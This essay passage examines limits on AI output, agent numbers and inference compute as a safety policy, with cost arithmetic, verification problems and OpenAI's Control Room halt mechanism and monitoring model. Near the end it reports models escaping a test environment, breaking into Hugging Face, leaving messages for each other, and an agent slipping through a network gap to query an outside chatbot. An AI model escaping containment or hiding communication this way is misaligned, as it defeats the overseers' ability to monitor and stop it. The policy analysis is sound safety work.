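Company frameworks follow the same logic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by what they can do, and in September 2026 the company placed a model in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity for the first time. According to *Path to Astra*, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Models in this category require stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under the AI Act, uses legal thresholds for computing power instead.

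OpenAI also gives some customers access to abilities that it withholds from others. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) describes its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, in which security staff who prove their identity get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or look for vulnerabilities. One model in the programme, GPT-5.5-Cyber was at first available only to people defending critical infrastructure. Unlike pricing tiers, which give customers more tokens, higher tiers in this programme give them more permissions.

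### Attacks that depend on volume

The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes three ways a model can increase cyberattacks. The model can do time-consuming work for attackers, so that each can carry out more attacks. It can raise the success rate, for instance by writing more convincing phishing emails. It can also enable attacks by people who could not have carried them out before. An output limit mainly counters the first of these. It does not make each email less convincing, and a per-account limit does not reduce the number of attackers.

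The institute gives an example. If a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's time, the same attacker can carry out 25% more attacks, because each now needs only 80% of the time. With a share *a* of the work automated, the number of attacks rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

Suppose a gang has time to carry out 100 attacks a year by hand, and a limit halves the AI work it can obtain. The gang can still do the rest by hand.

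| Share of each attack that AI can do | Attacks a year, no limit | Attacks a year, AI output halved | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125 | 113 | 10% |
| 50% | 200 | 150 | 25% |
| 80% | 500 | 300 | 40% |
| 95% | 2,000 | 1,050 | 48% |

The reduction is always half of *a*. A limit therefore achieves little while AI only assists human hackers and much more once AI does nearly all the work. The institute warns that real effects won't be this neat. Each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, which would slow growth, while cheap attacks may attract new criminals, which would speed it up.

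Some of the most costly cyberattacks in history used worms, programs that spread from one computer to another on their own. An attacker might need a lot of AI output to write and test a good worm, but an ordinary worm needs no more after release. An output limit would therefore have to stop the attacker during preparation, and the attacker could spread that work over months.

Weapons are even harder to control by limiting volume, because one correct answer could remove an obstacle that had stopped someone for years. The institute points out that a person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that novices in laboratory studies improve a good deal after their first failures. A would-be poisoner might therefore want help over a long period. Yet 50 questions a day for 90 days, with 500-token answers, would produce only 2.25 million tokens. Anthropic's lowest tier allows a customer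 to generate that many from Opus 5.5 in under six minutes, so a limit that ordinary customers could accept wouldn't stop this person.

### Research by thousands of agents

Automated research is at the other extreme. An unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to produce a formal proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. TechSpot reports that the system coordinated up to 10,000 agents, each a running copy of the model working on part of the task.

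That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. If the work divided perfectly, a limit of 1,000 agents would have stretched it to 37 days and a limit of 100 to a year. In practice, some steps have to wait for others and a large team duplicates effort, so a tenth of the agents would probably take less than ten times as long.

People worried about AI being used for AI research might want to limit agents because of the same arithmetic. Developers hope to use models to design and train their successors, and if each generation speeds up the next, abilities could improve faster than anyone can test them. Lehane writes that such fully autonomous improvement isn't happening, but that AI already accelerates parts of the research and can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Limiting the number of agents would slow the work they do. It would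 have less effect if the main delay is training experimental models, which uses a lot of hardware but produces little text.

### How many agents fit under a compute cap

A government that wanted to limit AI agents would probably find it easier to count chips than agents. Chips provide inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, and the government could estimate roughly how many agents a given amount supports.

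Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and those are the active ones.) A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Hardware that performs 10^18 useful operations a second can then produce

10^18 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 million tokens a second

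and if each agent writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for 100,000 agents.

This leaves out several factors. Agents also read, and a coding agent may read many tokens of code for each one it writes. A model working on a long document has to relate every new token to the earlier ones, which adds operations. Chips often run well below their advertised speed because they are waiting for data from memory. On the other hand, agents spend much of their time waiting for a program to finish or a web page to load, and other agents can use the hardware meanwhile.

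| Change to the estimate | Agents supported |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| Each agent reads nine tokens for every one it writes, at the same cost per token | 10,000 |
| The cap counts the chips' advertised speed, of which 30% is useful | 30,000 |
| Agents wait so often that they average 10 tokens a second | 500,000 |
| The model has 50 billion active parameters | 200,000 |

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It also treats all agents alike, although a hundred thousand copies of a weak model may accomplish less than a hundred copies of a strong one.

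The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for a regulator. If developers learn to get the same ability from half as many active parameters, a fixed cap allows twice as many agents. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A cap that permits 100,000 agents today would permit 800,000 equally able ones in three years. To keep the number of agents constant, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year and make companies switch off hardware they had already bought. A cap on tokens would avoid this problem but create another, because a better model may need fewer tokens to do the same task.

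### Proposals to cap computing power and AI labour

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, suggests ceilings of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. On the estimate above, the second ceiling would still allow ten million agents. It might prevent an enormous concentration of AI labour in one system, but it would have permitted a project a thousand times the size of the Navier–Stokes project.

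A much lower ceiling would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. The hardware that runs 100,000 agents produces five million tokens a second, or 432 billion a day. It could instead give 432 million people a 1,000-token answer every day, and a cap on computing power would restrict both uses alike. Lehane expects advanced AI to speed up the development of medicines and help solve long-standing scientific problems, and that work may need as much output as dangerous work does.

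A government could cap the number of agents instead, but it would have to define "agent". If the law counted running copies, a company could get more work from each one by giving it several tasks or running it on faster hardware. An agent that writes 500 tokens a second does as much work as ten agents that each write 50, provided it doesn't have to wait.

A narrower rule would restrict the AI labour used in AI research and leave chatbots alone. This would target the risk much better, but counting output would no longer be enough. Somebody would have to decide whether an agent that makes a program run faster is improving a product or helping to train the next model. A cap on all AI research would also slow safety work, such as Lehane's proposal that AI researchers, under human supervision, work on making later models easier to control. Exempting safety work would give every laboratory a reason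 to describe its work as safety research.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that companies respond to a partial limit by moving their hardware to other uses. In August 2026 the company moved Astra, its strongest model, to a more secure environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the number of graphics processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the processors and that the total in use fell by only about 2%. The restriction worked as intended for Astra, and moving work to weaker models may well have made it safer, but reducing total processor use would require a cap that covers all models.

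Leading developers have begun to ask for joint limits on what AI can do, rather than on how much it produces. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on ai-today.org, summarises a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI. They propose limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and raising the limit as confidence in safety grows. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model, but the proposal does not set the exact threshold.

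Altman and Brockman mainly argue that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, whereas under a common rule each knows what the others have to do. The argument applies equally to output. If only one company halved the number of its research agents, it would fall behind without making the world much safer. A common cap raises the question of how to divide it among companies. Equal shares would favour small companies, while shares based on present use would protect the leaders, so OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer. According to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which deals mostly with cyber defence, OpenAI has promised more concrete proposals for slowing frontier AI development.

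### Open-weight models, rival providers and internal use

API limits apply to customers. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem ran inside the company that made them, on a model outsiders could not buy. The limits that matter for automated AI research are therefore those a developer applies to its own staff, and a regulator would need to see the developer's internal records.

By contrast, anyone can run an open-weight model, and the developer has no records of its use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a developer has very few ways to withdraw a model after making its weights widely available. Lehane expects open models to come close to today's frontier. If they do, limits on commercial services would delay misuse of a given ability only until someone released an open model that had it.

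People who run open models still need hardware. On the earlier assumptions, 100 agents need 10^15 useful operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. If 30% of those are useful, four chips would be enough, and a criminal gang could buy or rent four without attracting attention. A hundred thousand agents would need about 3,300 chips, which few organisations outside the industry own. Most would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could ask what they were for. Limits on computing power could therefore work against the largest operations even when the model is open, but would do little against small ones.

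OpenAI wants governments to require companies that host and run AI models to secure the systems they control. A law could require the same companies to report unusually large users. Lehane warns that frontier safety rules should not become a disguised policy against open-weight models. He argues that most of these models compete on cost and control, and that local versions are useful for cybersecurity. A duty to report only the very largest users would address his concern, because someone running a model on a few chips of their own would never reach the threshold.

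Customers can also split their work between providers, as authors can between platforms, unless the providers compare their records. The resulting loss of privacy seems acceptable for a few hundred very large customers, because large companies have less claim to anonymity than someone asking a chatbot about an illness.

### Verification between states

Lehane writes that OpenAI is increasingly convinced that compatible international standards are needed because models and expertise move across borders. An international cap would require each government to believe the others were complying, and inference is difficult to monitor.

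Training a frontier model occupies a lot of hardware for a long time and produces a new set of weights. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of those weights, so that an inspector could later check them against the developer's account of the training. Running a finished model doesn't change its weights, so a snapshot would show which model was on the chip, but not whether it had been used for harmless or harmful purposes, or how many tokens it had generated.

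Inference is also easy to divide between sites. The 3,300 chips in the estimate fit in part of one data centre, but a government could also spread them over ten sites. Satellites and electricity meters can reveal a large building that uses a lot of power, but they can't distinguish one large data centre from another.

Inspectors could count chips, at least where they had records of sales. If a country had 100,000 H100s, all running the model in the estimate at 30% efficiency, it could support at most about three million agents. This gives an upper limit without anyone reading an output, but the limit is crude because the country may have good reasons to own the chips, and the number of agents per chip rises as models become more efficient.

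A more exact check would need meters in the chips, or in the software that runs them, to record how much each model generates. Governments would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the meters and that the meters didn't leak commercial or military secrets. A cap could still be useful without perfect verification if a small breach gave little advantage. That may be true of routine work but is less likely for AI research, where a modest lead might grow.

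### An emergency stop inside one company

OpenAI already has central control over model output within the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains its models from training to release. One part of this is Control Room, a system connected to every research job that runs a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

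A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the mechanism:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work, and raises an alarm or pauses the job if it finds a problem.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
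4. If it doesn't, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again.

OpenAI strengthened its controls after two escapes. In July 2026 its models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agents left messages for each other in an internal service that stored software components. The service became unstable and went down on 4 July, and the security response began the next day. If the agents' traffic caused the failure, a rate limit on that service might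 have exposed them sooner.

The second escape was much smaller. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. At 50 tokens a second, an agent can write about 450,000 tokens in that time, compared with 1,750 in 35 seconds. For 10,000 agents, the figures are 4.5 billion and 17.5 million. Stopping a misbehaving system faster limits how much it can do, so a faster stop is a kind of volume control.

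Control Room stops a job because of something the job has done, however little it has written, whereas a standing limit would stop any job that had written too much, even if it was harmless. The agent that questioned the chatbot would probably have stayed within any reasonable quota, so an output cap would have missed it. But a halt can't prevent harm that the monitors fail to recognise, while a cap would at least restrict its scale. A cap is also a burden every day, while a halt, apart from its monitoring, is a burden only when someone uses it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* shows that the monitoring takes substantial computing power. If it takes 20% of a fixed amount, only 80% is left for everything else.

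The same software could enforce a standing limit with little change. It already checks whether a job has permission to continue, and it could also check whether the job has any of its allowance left. The technical obstacle to capping agents within a laboratory is therefore small. However, the laboratory lacks a reason to choose a low limit, and outsiders lack a way to confirm that the laboratory has kept to it. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, but 凤凰网 reports that the company's public services have separate shutdown arrangements, so a limit on OpenAI's total output would have to combine the two systems.

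### Strengthening defences instead

Governments could also work to make society harder to harm. OpenAI argues that AI now gives defenders a temporary advantage, because they can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. It wants governments to help defenders get strong models and to deal with old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

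When successful attacks are rare, halving the success rate does about as much good as halving the number of attempts. Lowering the success rate also works against attackers beyond the reach of output limits, including those with open-weight models, stolen accounts or the support of a foreign government. In biology, the equivalent is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A California bill that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026 would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards. Screening can catch a dangerous order regardless of how many AI answers the customer used, even if they learned what to order from a textbook instead.

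Defences also have limits. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cautions that organisations are slow to adopt new tools and install patches, and that many old systems can no longer be patched. Open-source maintainers already receive more reports of genuine flaws than they can handle. Giving defenders more AI output would add to this backlog unless it also helped them write and test patches.

Slow repairs are a reason to use both. If repairs take six months, anything that delays attackers by six months is valuable, even if it later fails. Staged access is a better way to gain that time than a flat cap, because defenders need high volumes too. Someone checking ten million lines of code for flaws may use far more tokens than a criminal who needs to find only one, so giving them the same cap would hurt the defender more.

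Resilience helps least against the risks of automated AI research. Better passwords and DNA screening reduce the damage that a dangerous model could do, but they don't slow its development or give people longer to test it. People also can't prepare specifically for abilities they haven't seen yet. The case for a limit in AI is therefore strongest for research agents inside the few companies that can run them by the thousand, provided that those companies' rivals accept the limit too.
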